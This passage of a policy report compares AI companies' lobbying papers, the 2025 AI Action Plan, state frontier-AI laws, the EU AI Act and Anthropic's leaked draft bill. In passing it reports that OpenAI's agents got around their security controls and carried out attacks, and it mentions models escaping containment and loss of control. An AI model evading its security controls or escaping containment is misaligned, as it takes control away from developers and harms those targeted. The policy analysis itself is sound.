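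These laws could be read as the companies' own work. Developers designed the first safety frameworks, and SB 53 and RAISE became weaker while industry lobbied against stricter versions. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that many people saw the changes to RAISE as a concession to the technology industry. The laws still let developers choose most of their own safety methods. Gounardes complained that technology companies and venture capitalists had tried to "literally write their own AI safety laws", although he thought legislators had fought back successfully.

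The other reading is that legislators turned the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Wiener described SB 53 this way, and Anthropic agreed that the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. Publishing a framework had helped a company's reputation, but the company could drop it at any time. California now requires large developers to have one and can fine them for breaking it. The same duty will begin in New York in January 2027 and in Illinois a year later.

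The evidence supports the second reading for what the laws require, and the first for much of what they leave out. The companies supplied the basic idea of a safety framework, and legislators made it compulsory and added incident reports. Industry pressure probably helped to remove the ban on unsafe models, the higher fines and the early warnings about stolen weights. It probably also helped to remove audits from the California and New York bills, but Illinois restored them with OpenAI's support. The standard became stricter between September 2025 and July 2026, which would not have happened if companies had fully controlled it.

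The penalties and the frameworks themselves determine how much the duties constrain developers. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million, or about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 rate. The damage to its reputation would probably harm the company more. A developer can also protect itself by promising little, since an auditor can't easily find a breach of a vague commitment. Illinois limits this by requiring every framework to cover ten topics, including risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but the law lets developers decide how much risk to accept.

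## From company proposals to federal and European policy

Congress has passed no law like those in California, New York and Illinois, but the federal government has left a clearer record of what companies asked for. In February 2025, the White House invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal research office that helped run the consultation, lists 10,068 responses. All five companies responded. The administration published its plan on 23 July, four months after the companies responded, so readers can compare their requests with its decisions.

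IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the plan as an advisory document without the force of law. A company whose request the administration adopted had therefore won a recommendation to federal agencies, which is weaker than a provision in a statute.

### The AI Action Plan, request by request

The letters from OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2025) are public, as is Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Axios (2025) reported on a summary of Microsoft's filing. Meta did not publicise its proposals (Fortune, 2025), but it gave its letter to Platformer (*America crafts an AI action plan*).

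The table compares the main requests in these documents with the final text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). "Refused" includes requests that the administration left out.

| Request | Companies | Result | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of frontier models, in cooperation with developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Adopted | CAISI leads the tests |
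| Checks on foreign models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Adopted | CAISI looks for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Intelligence on foreign AI development | Anthropic | Adopted | A priority for several agencies |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Adopted | Exemptions from environmental review; use of federal land |
| More AI in government | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Adopted | Access for all staff whose work could benefit |
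| Support for open models | Meta, OpenAI | Adopted | Help for research and small firms |
| Resistance to foreign AI rules | OpenAI, Google | Adopted | Diplomacy against "burdensome regulations" |
| Federal override of state laws on frontier AI | OpenAI, Google | Partly | Less federal money for states with burdensome laws |
| A three-tier export rule with more countries in the top tier | OpenAI | Partly | Exports to allies, without tiers |
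| Action against chip smuggling | Anthropic, Google | Partly | Location checks and more monitoring abroad |
| Threat intelligence for AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Partly | A new sharing centre, mainly for critical infrastructure |
| Better data on AI and jobs | Anthropic | Partly | Studies that use existing surveys |
| Protection against AI fraud | Microsoft | Partly | Guidance on deepfakes in court |
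| Protection for training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Refused | Nothing |
| Purchase commitments and guarantees for AI infrastructure | OpenAI | Refused | Nothing |
| A target of 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Anthropic | Refused | No target |
| Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | Anthropic | Refused | No mention of the chip |
| No liability for developers when users misuse a model | Google | Refused | Only a review of earlier consumer protection cases |
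| Easier immigration for AI experts | Google | Refused | Nothing |

The companies got most of what they agreed on. Six of the seven adopted requests came from at least two of the five companies, while five of the six refused requests came from only one. This doesn't show that their letters persuaded anyone, because many others had asked for the same things. Meta, for example, can't claim much credit for the passage on open models. Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute, put open innovation first among its recommendations, and BSA (2025), the software trade group, asked for support for open source, more research money and more AI in federal agencies. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) found similar requests from businesses and academic bodies.

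Trump had also set the general direction before the companies sent their letters. His January order called for American dominance in AI, and the White House asked the public how to avoid burdening companies unnecessarily. OpenAI began its letter with a sentence from the order, and Google quoted a line from a speech by Vice President Vance.

The clause on foreign AI is the best candidate for influence by a single company. Anthropic wanted the study of adversaries' AI development to become a top intelligence priority, and the administration told several agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier projects. The wording of OpenAI's letter also closely matches the plan. OpenAI proposed checking foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and under the plan CAISI is to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". These are stock phrases in security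 policy, so the resemblance proves little. Google and OpenAI also permitted reuse without attribution, so officials did not need to credit them.

On the day the plan was released, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its March letter. This is broadly fair, but one of its examples is wrong, or at least badly worded. Anthropic credited the administration with telling the White House budget office to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal use of AI. That phrase comes from Anthropic's letter. The plan gives the budget office several tasks, some on the use of AI in government, but not this one.

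### What the administration refused

The most conspicuous request the plan left out was legal protection for training on copyrighted works. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked for it, and Meta wanted Trump to declare such training legal by executive order. Georgetown Law called the plan's silence on copyright a "surprising snub" to the industry. Trump did side with the companies in a speech on the day the plan was released, saying they could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. But the speech did not change copyright law, and the companies still had to defend themselves in court.

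The companies made conflicting proposals on exports. OpenAI wanted to modify a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Anthropic wanted to tighten it, for example by lowering the limit of 1,700 advanced chips (worth about $40 million) that buyers in the middle tier could order without review. Google complained that the rule burdened American cloud providers. The administration dropped the rule in May, two months before the plan appeared. This was closest to Google's position, but chip makers had also opposed the rule.

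Anthropic lost more clearly on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. The administration restricted it in April and reversed the decision in July. Anthropic objected that the chip would give Chinese developers memory they couldn't yet get at home. It also regretted that the plan did not do more to make developers publicly report their safety tests. In March, Anthropic had asked the administration only to "encourage" disclosure, so officials did not have to reject a binding rule before July.

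State laws are the hardest case to classify. OpenAI had proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with federal testers in exchange for protection from state rules on frontier model security. The administration adopted the voluntary testing but, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, could not provide the protection by itself, because only Congress can override state law. Instead, federal agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they awarded money for AI. The administration also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but nobody defined the term. Developers that wanted one predictable set of rules still faced the states' laws, along with a new dispute about which laws might lead a state to lose funding. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned of "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty" for both states and companies.

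Hall made this remark in Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, which judged that the companies would get nearly everything they had asked for, except on copyright. That is roughly right about the requests they shared but too strong about their other requests. More than 90 public interest groups took a similar view to Engadget's and launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" to counter what they saw as lobbying influence, Axios (2025) reported. Their complaint about who benefited was reasonable, but the letters are weaker evidence that lobbying produced the result, because the administration and the companies already agreed on so much.

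### Rivalry with China as an argument

Several of the letters used competition with China as an argument. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's description of a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. He argues that officials and companies use this language strategically to promote the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race.

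Abiri then asks whether the sacrifice would work. It makes sense only if a faster country keeps its lead, if rules slow developers down, and if the added speed makes the country safer. On the first point, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that disappears in months is a poor reason to weaken rules that protect people for years. A company could answer that a narrow lead makes every month more valuable. Abiri's reply depends on the second point. He argues that good rules slow developers only a little, but concedes that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. Those findings may not apply to rules on testing AI models.

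The quotations are accurate, but they make the two companies' arguments look more alike than they were. OpenAI cited China throughout its letter to justify proposals on state laws, exports, copyright, energy and government purchasing. Google mostly wrote about competition in general and named China only when discussing patents.

Companies also cited competition with China in support of opposite policies. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model called R1. OpenAI used it to argue that without the right to train on copyrighted material, "the race for AI is effectively over". Meta used it to argue against export controls on open models. Platformer observed that both companies had wanted these policies before DeepSeek became widely known. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, and concluded that the government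 needed more capacity to test models. In a separate part of its letter, it asked for tighter chip controls to widen America's lead. Anthropic thus treated rivalry with China as a reason for more government action, which Abiri's account of company rhetoric doesn't explain well.

Platformer's writer thought that Anthropic was hiding its safety concerns in the language of national security. He also counted only one use of the word "safety" in OpenAI's letter. The word appears at least three times, but his point still holds because one use is in the name of the AI Safety Institute and the other two concern policy abroad.

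Companies that cited China did not reliably get what they wanted. Their request for faster permits succeeded, but their request on copyright and Anthropic's attempt to keep the H20 chip out of China failed.

### Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In March the industry group TechNet had asked for a narrower pause on state laws about developing frontier models, to last until national standards existed. Anthropic called the ten-year moratorium "too blunt an instrument". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July.

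The next serious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Like OpenAI's blueprint, it included incident reports and money for CAISI. This overlap doesn't establish that either text influenced the other, because they appeared in the same week and California and New York had already required incident reports.

OpenAI next supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. CBS News reported on 15 September that Lehane had endorsed the bill's proposal for independent audits at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. OpenAI had already asked Congress for annual audits in June, but it was now supporting a bill that Congress could vote on. The audit clause was already in the bill when OpenAI endorsed it, as had been the case in Illinois.

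A week earlier, OpenAI had published the longer list of mandatory rules that it wanted before Congress adjourned. According to The Next Web, the list added two requirements to the testing and incident reports OpenAI had already proposed: monitoring for misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) and prompt written notice whenever a model got around its security controls. The second described almost exactly what OpenAI's own agents had recently done. Both went well beyond OpenAI's position in March 2025, when it wanted cooperation with the government to be "purely voluntary".

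Congress was not ready to act on the list. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, preferred a "partnership" with AI companies. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, fearing the talks would let the industry police itself. Because the companies disagreed, legislators had no single industry position to adopt.

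By early December, members of Congress were considering stricter proposals. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, and none had become law.

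OpenAI preferred that the Commerce Department handle testing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for evaluations. But on the two most contested points, the bills are closer to Anthropic's framework than to OpenAI's June blueprint, which rejected a government veto and asked for preemption. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government could block a model, but developers would have few rules about how to build a safe one.

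The SAFE AI Act most clearly resembles a company's essays. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Amodei had called for both in September, though he wanted outside groups to do the evaluating. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which none of the five companies had proposed in its main policy papers. The September incidents and the public alarm that followed could explain much of the bill without Amodei's essays. Anthropic was also circulating its own bill text by October, so any influence it had may not have come mainly from the published essays.

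### What happened to licensing

Microsoft's 2023 proposal for licences is the clearest failure among the major company proposals. Congress never voted on it, even though it had unusually good prospects. Altman had recommended much the same to senators nine days earlier, and in September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licences in their own outline for an AI law. The proposal's failure suggests that large companies don't always get the regulation they ask for.

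The federal government never required AI developers to obtain licences. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but not to obtain permission. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In March, the requests that Axios listed from Microsoft's filing included data centres, the electric grid, training and cybersecurity, but not licences. In May, the company's president gave the Senate testimony titled *Winning the AI race* (Smith, 2025).

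The change of administration probably mattered more than the merits of licensing or the objection that licences protect large companies from new ones. An agency that could refuse licences was hard to reconcile with a White House that wanted to remove regulations, and Microsoft had nothing to gain by repeating its request.

Schiff's MONITOR Act revives the idea of requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is closer to Microsoft's 2023 paper than to anything OpenAI or Google proposed in 2026. The similarity is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the bill, because governments have long approved medicines and aircraft before sale, and Amodei had made the comparison with aircraft only months earlier.

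### Orders from the White House

After Congress declined to override state AI laws, Trump took up the issue again in December 2025. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. OpenAI and Google had wanted relief from state laws, and this was an attempt to provide it without Congress. But a lawsuit can take years, and a president can't preempt a state law by order, which helps explain why OpenAI turned to similar laws in several states.

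A company can easily lose a policy it appeared to have won. The Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had broadly wanted. Less than a year later, Trump's order of June 2026 gave the job to the National Security Agency. The Action Plan had given CAISI no legal protection, so OpenAI had good reason to want a statute that made it permanent.

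OpenAI's blueprint and the order came out within about a day of each other, too close together for either to be a response to the other. The order is evidence against the idea that the White House was simply writing what OpenAI told it to.

### Europe

In September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper to try to influence the draft AI Act. The company did not publish the paper, so it was closer to a private lobbying document than to a policy paper. TIME obtained it through a freedom of information request and reported on it in June 2023.

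The draft Act placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Some legislators wanted to include general-purpose models, because anyone could use them for such tasks. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave developers of general-purpose systems a separate, shorter list of duties and did not treat those systems as inherently high-risk.

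OpenAI had asked for this change before legislators made it. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so the result can't be credited to OpenAI's paper alone. OpenAI's argument was fair, because a hospital or an employer knows more about how it uses a model than the developer does. But only the developer can fix some faults, such as a model's tendency to explain how to make a weapon. The final Act, adopted in 2024, addressed this by placing extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Anthropic chose the same figure for its American framework two years later, and may have borrowed it from the Act.

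The Act left many details to a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers got dedicated workshops with the drafters while other participants had less access. The drafters needed information that the developers had, and Wagner expected an industry to gain influence over technical rules in this way.

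The chapter on safety and security requires a signatory to write a safety framework, report on its models and notify the authorities of serious incidents. The framework requirement came from what companies were already doing, as in California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the law.

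Google signed the European code only months after asking the White House to oppose "overly broad disclosure requirements", citing the EU's plans as an example. OpenAI had also asked the administration to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms. The Action Plan tells American diplomats to resist burdensome regulation and "vague 'codes of conduct'" in international bodies, though it doesn't name the European code. A company can therefore influence European policy through Washington as well as Brussels, and the two efforts may be inconsistent.

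Under the Act, the Commission could begin enforcing the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026. By then, European governments were reconsidering strict rules. In September, The Next Web wrote that OpenAI was asking Congress for something close to the structure that the EU had just agreed to scale back.

### When company papers matter most

The successful requests mostly gave officials a way to do what they already wanted to do. The Trump administration wanted data centres, exports and AI in government, and the companies supplied details. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict this. It also explains why licensing made no progress after 2024, even though Microsoft's paper had not changed.

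Requests did worse when somebody else stood to lose and could oppose them. More than 400 people from Hollywood signed a letter against weakening copyright, and two newspaper groups ran editorials. Anthropic's proposal on the H20 would have cost Nvidia sales. The states had an interest in keeping their powers. By contrast, no organised group had much to lose from better intelligence on foreign AI, which Anthropic got without visible support from the other four companies.

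Timing probably matters too. OpenAI wrote to European officials while they were still deciding which models the AI Act should cover, but it endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits after they were in the bill. Only the message to European officials could have changed who had to comply. Companies have an advantage when legislators leave details for later, as the EU did with its code, because developers can then point to methods they already use. The December bills would also leave many details to a new regulator. If one passes, the companies' most influential papers may be their technical comments to that regulator, even though far fewer people will read them than Amodei's essays.

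## Public proposals compared with private lobbying

AI companies also give legislators proposals that they don't publish. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Politico had spoken to three people who knew about the effort, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the company's June framework. Both texts are now public, so readers can check this.

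### The draft bill and the June framework

The table compares the main clauses. Its account of the draft relies on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| | June framework | Draft bill | The draft is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block a model | Optional; legislators could begin with less | Included | Stronger |
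| Grounds for blocking | A significant risk of catastrophe, or missing or inadequate reports and reviews | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Narrower |
| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | The first three; separate provisions deal with automated research | Narrower for blocking |
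| Who decides | An agency, or a court as one option | A federal court | Equal to the more cautious option |
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; preferably paid with public or pooled money | Certify themselves; the developer may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Weaker |
| State safety laws | Stand unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Weaker |
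| Lawsuits and unclear cases | State liability law survives; ambiguity favours the states | The same | Equal |

The spokesperson's statement is therefore only partly right. Most of the draft's ideas come from the framework, but where the framework offered several options, Anthropic often chose one that was easier on developers. The draft would create the power described in The Next Web's June headline, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, but would make that power hard to use.

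Anthropic took the figures in its harm threshold from California's SB 53 but uses them for a different purpose. SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for, and a model only has to be capable of contributing to one. In Anthropic's draft, they limit when the government may act, and the danger must also be foreseeable and imminent. A court would have to decide how likely a disaster must be to meet that standard. OpenAI's agents did little economic damage in the attacks that alarmed Amodei in September, so to block the model behind them, officials would have had to persuade a judge that the model was about to do something far worse.

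If government scientists thought a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a ban and make its own detailed case, even if an independent evaluator had already reached the same conclusion. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would probably do so anyway, since that danger is the reason for the case, but a statute that lists only the harms of a ban helps the developer's lawyers.

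The draft also gives the government less help in finding the danger. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence or have to meet any standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote on social media that auditors would inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The draft expressly allows a developer to pay its own evaluator, which the June framework had left unclear.

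An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of the end of the assessment. If it found the virus problem in the first week of a two-month review, it could apparently wait until the review was over to report it.

### The trade over state laws

Anthropic publicly told Congress in June not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. The draft would override the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The federal system it would create in their place hardly meets Anthropic's condition, because evaluators would certify themselves and officials could seldom use their blocking power.

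Hashim, who writes for Transformer, found that the draft's approach to preemption was similar to that of the bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, at the time. Both would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and left child safety to the states. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing unsafe models in 2025, but the governor had it removed. Anthropic's draft would have prevented any state from enacting a similar ban. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder for courts to block or restrict a frontier model than under existing law.

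A weak federal law would matter less if officials could strengthen it later. The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that preempts many state rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Anthropic's own 2025 objection to rigid standards was a good argument for letting an agency update the rules.

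The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's June blueprint, which developed preemption much more fully than the tests and institutions meant to replace state law. Anthropic's draft is a clearer example because it was written as a bill. Congress could have enacted its preemption clause at once, but the quality of the evaluators would have depended on a market that barely exists.

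Hashim preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research. These areas are important because a developer that can't protect a model's weights can't keep its other safety promises either. He still called the draft much weaker overall because of how it dealt with evaluators and blocking.

### Anthropic's defence

Gold (2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who had reviewed OpenAI's blueprint in June, reprinted the reply with his objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

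Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill. Anthropic had given a few offices a translation of its ideas, which did not include everything it hoped to see in law. Some proposals, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were too new to put into legislative language. Cimino's explanation fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, in which companies mostly help legislators who are already working on an issue. It also explains why the draft had no speed limits, but not why its rules on evaluators were weak, since the framework had set out better ones four months earlier.

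Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Anthropic would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Letting states set standards for evaluators would help protect the auditing rules that California had adopted in September. Cimino also pointed out that some members of Congress would not vote for an AI law unless it limited regulation. Anthropic may have judged that a bill without preemption could not pass. But the need for those votes explains only part of the draft, which could have paired the same preemption clause with licensed evaluators.

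Cimino accepted that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, and compared this to how urgent workplace and chemical dangers are handled. Mowshowitz thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. Under workplace safety law, the government can ask a district court to stop an imminent danger and can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. In practice, the dangerous activity stops before the two sides argue the case. Mowshowitz wanted the same for AI models because some mistakes, such as a permanent loss of control, can't be undone.

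Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Stanciuc reported that it barred any agency or official other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if an official uses an export rule to take a model off the market, and Congress would have to say which law prevailed in that case.

Anthropic had a good reason to want a formal process. Mowshowitz believed that the government could already take down a model first and argue later, and that it had done so with Anthropic's Fable 5 in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". The Institute for Law & AI, Bullock's organisation, called it a serious problem that officials were relying on powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company, and wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible. The Institute therefore supported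 one of the draft's main aims, although Bullock criticised its plan for evaluators.

Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought the draft reflected this experience. Mowshowitz wrote, in a remark Hashim quotes, that Anthropic feared the government's power over itself more than the government's lack of power over everyone else. That fear plausibly explains the court process, which protects a developer from officials who dislike it. It explains the evaluator provisions less well, because letting evaluators certify themselves does little to protect Anthropic from a hostile government and makes evaluation cheaper and less strict for every developer.

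Cimino also thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that the threshold had always been a compromise between industry and people worried about AI, but argued that that summer's incidents had changed the balance of power. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic circulated the draft as late as September, when it could have asked for more.

### Amodei's November essay

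Six weeks after the leak, on 30 November, Amodei published an outline for a much stricter law. He had long argued that Anthropic could improve the whole industry by adopting good practices and persuading rivals to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He acknowledged that this works better for the leading company, and that a leading company also speeds up the field. He now thought voluntary efforts were not enough, because a single company that refused to cooperate could put the public at risk.

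Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, went through his five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or begins using one internally. It also discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
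3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle reverses several clauses of the draft. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, but Amodei wanted them to be licensed. He wrote of an "unacceptable risk" instead of a fixed number of casualties, and added other national security risks to the draft's three dangers. He still wanted protection from arbitrary and secret decisions, but through a "well-defined administrative process", not necessarily a court order. In the virus case, the agency could presumably block the model on its own authority, and the developer could challenge the decision afterwards.

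Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, interpreted the essay as favouring a federal minimum safety standard that states could exceed. Amodei reportedly went further in December, saying that the draft's preemption text had gone too far and that he had not read it. If so, the company's chief executive had written the essays that the public was reading but had not checked the bill that legislators were studying.

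The leak and the change in Congress both came before the essay, so it is hard to tell which influenced it more. By 30 November, Democrats had won both houses and were promising AI legislation, and a company that expected stricter rules would gain little by defending a weak bill. Amodei had called for embedded evaluators and pacing in September, before the leak, and Cimino had said that Anthropic was still working out how to turn those ideas into policy. The third, fourth and fifth principles therefore seem to continue earlier plans. The proposal for licensed evaluators looks more like a response to criticism, although Anthropic had already shown in June that it knew the evaluators' independence was a problem.

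Asking for a strict law may also carry little immediate risk. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that Congress passed. If Amodei expected the same, he could support strict rules with little chance that Anthropic would soon have to follow them. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate.

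Anthropic's own conduct is better evidence than its requests, because the steps it has taken slow the company in a race with OpenAI and Google. It adopted a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may work on improving later ones, and delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would use the time to improve the model's security and alignment. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

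The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants by law, which would last 60 to 90 days according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's account of the speed limit. If a company finished a stronger model every 120 days and immediately used each one to help develop the next, a 14-day wait would remove about 12% of the time each model spends on that work, while a 90-day wait would remove 75%. Anthropic has a fair reason to do less voluntarily, since its rivals have not promised to wait at all. But its shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, so investors may not have expected the 14 days to hurt the business much.

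Amodei also wanted to prevent China from catching up while American companies slowed down. He proposed combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. These measures would make a slowdown safer if the main danger is an authoritarian state with better AI. They would also protect Anthropic from foreign competitors.

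Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. For legislators, the contents of Anthropic's next draft bill matter more. The June framework sounded stricter than the bill that followed it, and the five principles leave drafters even more room than the framework did.

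### OpenAI and political money

No federal draft bill by OpenAI is public. The closest equivalent is the paper it sent privately to European officials in 2022, in which it argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. Eight months later, Altman publicly asked American senators to consider licences for powerful models. The two requests don't strictly conflict, since a legislator could exempt GPT-3 and still license something far more capable. But the private request would have reduced OpenAI's duties under a law the EU was already drafting, whereas nobody had yet drafted the American law Altman was suggesting.

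In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI stated that it had made no donations to candidates, campaigns or super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. OpenAI also did not have a political committee funded by its employees, though many technology companies do. It promised to be open about any change.

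OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have supported a super PAC called Leading the Future. OpenAI said they did so in a personal capacity. It also said that it did not direct the group or have any insight into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

The separation matters because the group and the company have taken different positions. Leading the Future has campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and OpenAI now names that law as one of three models for a federal one. The Brockmans' donations aren't proof of what OpenAI wants, since employees at every AI company give to causes their employers don't share. But Brockman is a co-founder who signs some of OpenAI's policy statements, including the November call to keep people in control of AI. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a strict bill may worry about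 the super PAC's advertisements regardless of what OpenAI proposes in its blueprint.

OpenAI's statement also doesn't mention donations to nonprofit advocacy groups, which can campaign on policy and often don't have to name their donors. OpenAI may not have made any such donations, but the statement doesn't rule them out. OpenAI asked the public to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly. That standard is reasonable for a company that discloses everything important, but it leaves out private meetings, including the lobbying of governors that Lehane has described.

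### Trade associations

Google, Meta and Microsoft can also let their trade associations make unpopular requests. Google and Meta are members of TechNet, which objected to the independent audits in Illinois. Microsoft belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed California's two bills on AI auditors.

Each association's position differs somewhat from its members' papers:

- **Google** accepts annual audits in its plan for an industry-funded regulator. It could consistently share TechNet's worry about auditors' subjective judgements, because its own plan would begin with a check on whether a company had followed its stated process.
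- **Meta** has said nothing about outside audits in Zuckerberg's main essay on AI policy. TechNet's letter is a clue to what Meta may think, but a weak one, because Meta is one of many members.
- **Microsoft** wanted licences with outside testing in 2023. The Business Software Alliance's opposition to the Californian bills suggests that its members had less enthusiasm for outside checks by 2026, at least at state level. Microsoft may have disagreed with the association or changed its own position.

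An association usually looks for a position that most of its members can accept, so its letters may be more cautious than any one member's would be. A company can benefit from this by publishing a constructive paper under its own name while paying dues to a group that opposes similar rules in legislatures. To detect this, legislators can ask the company whether it supports the association's letter. A company that wants the rule can say so publicly, as OpenAI did when it endorsed the Illinois audits while TechNet objected to them.

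### What leaks and filings can show

American law requires lobbyists to report every quarter the total spent, the subjects and bills discussed, and the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted. They don't have to name the legislators or explain what the client asked them to do. If two companies each spend $1 million in a quarter and list the FRONTIER Act, their reports could look identical even if one asked for stricter audits and the other for no audits.

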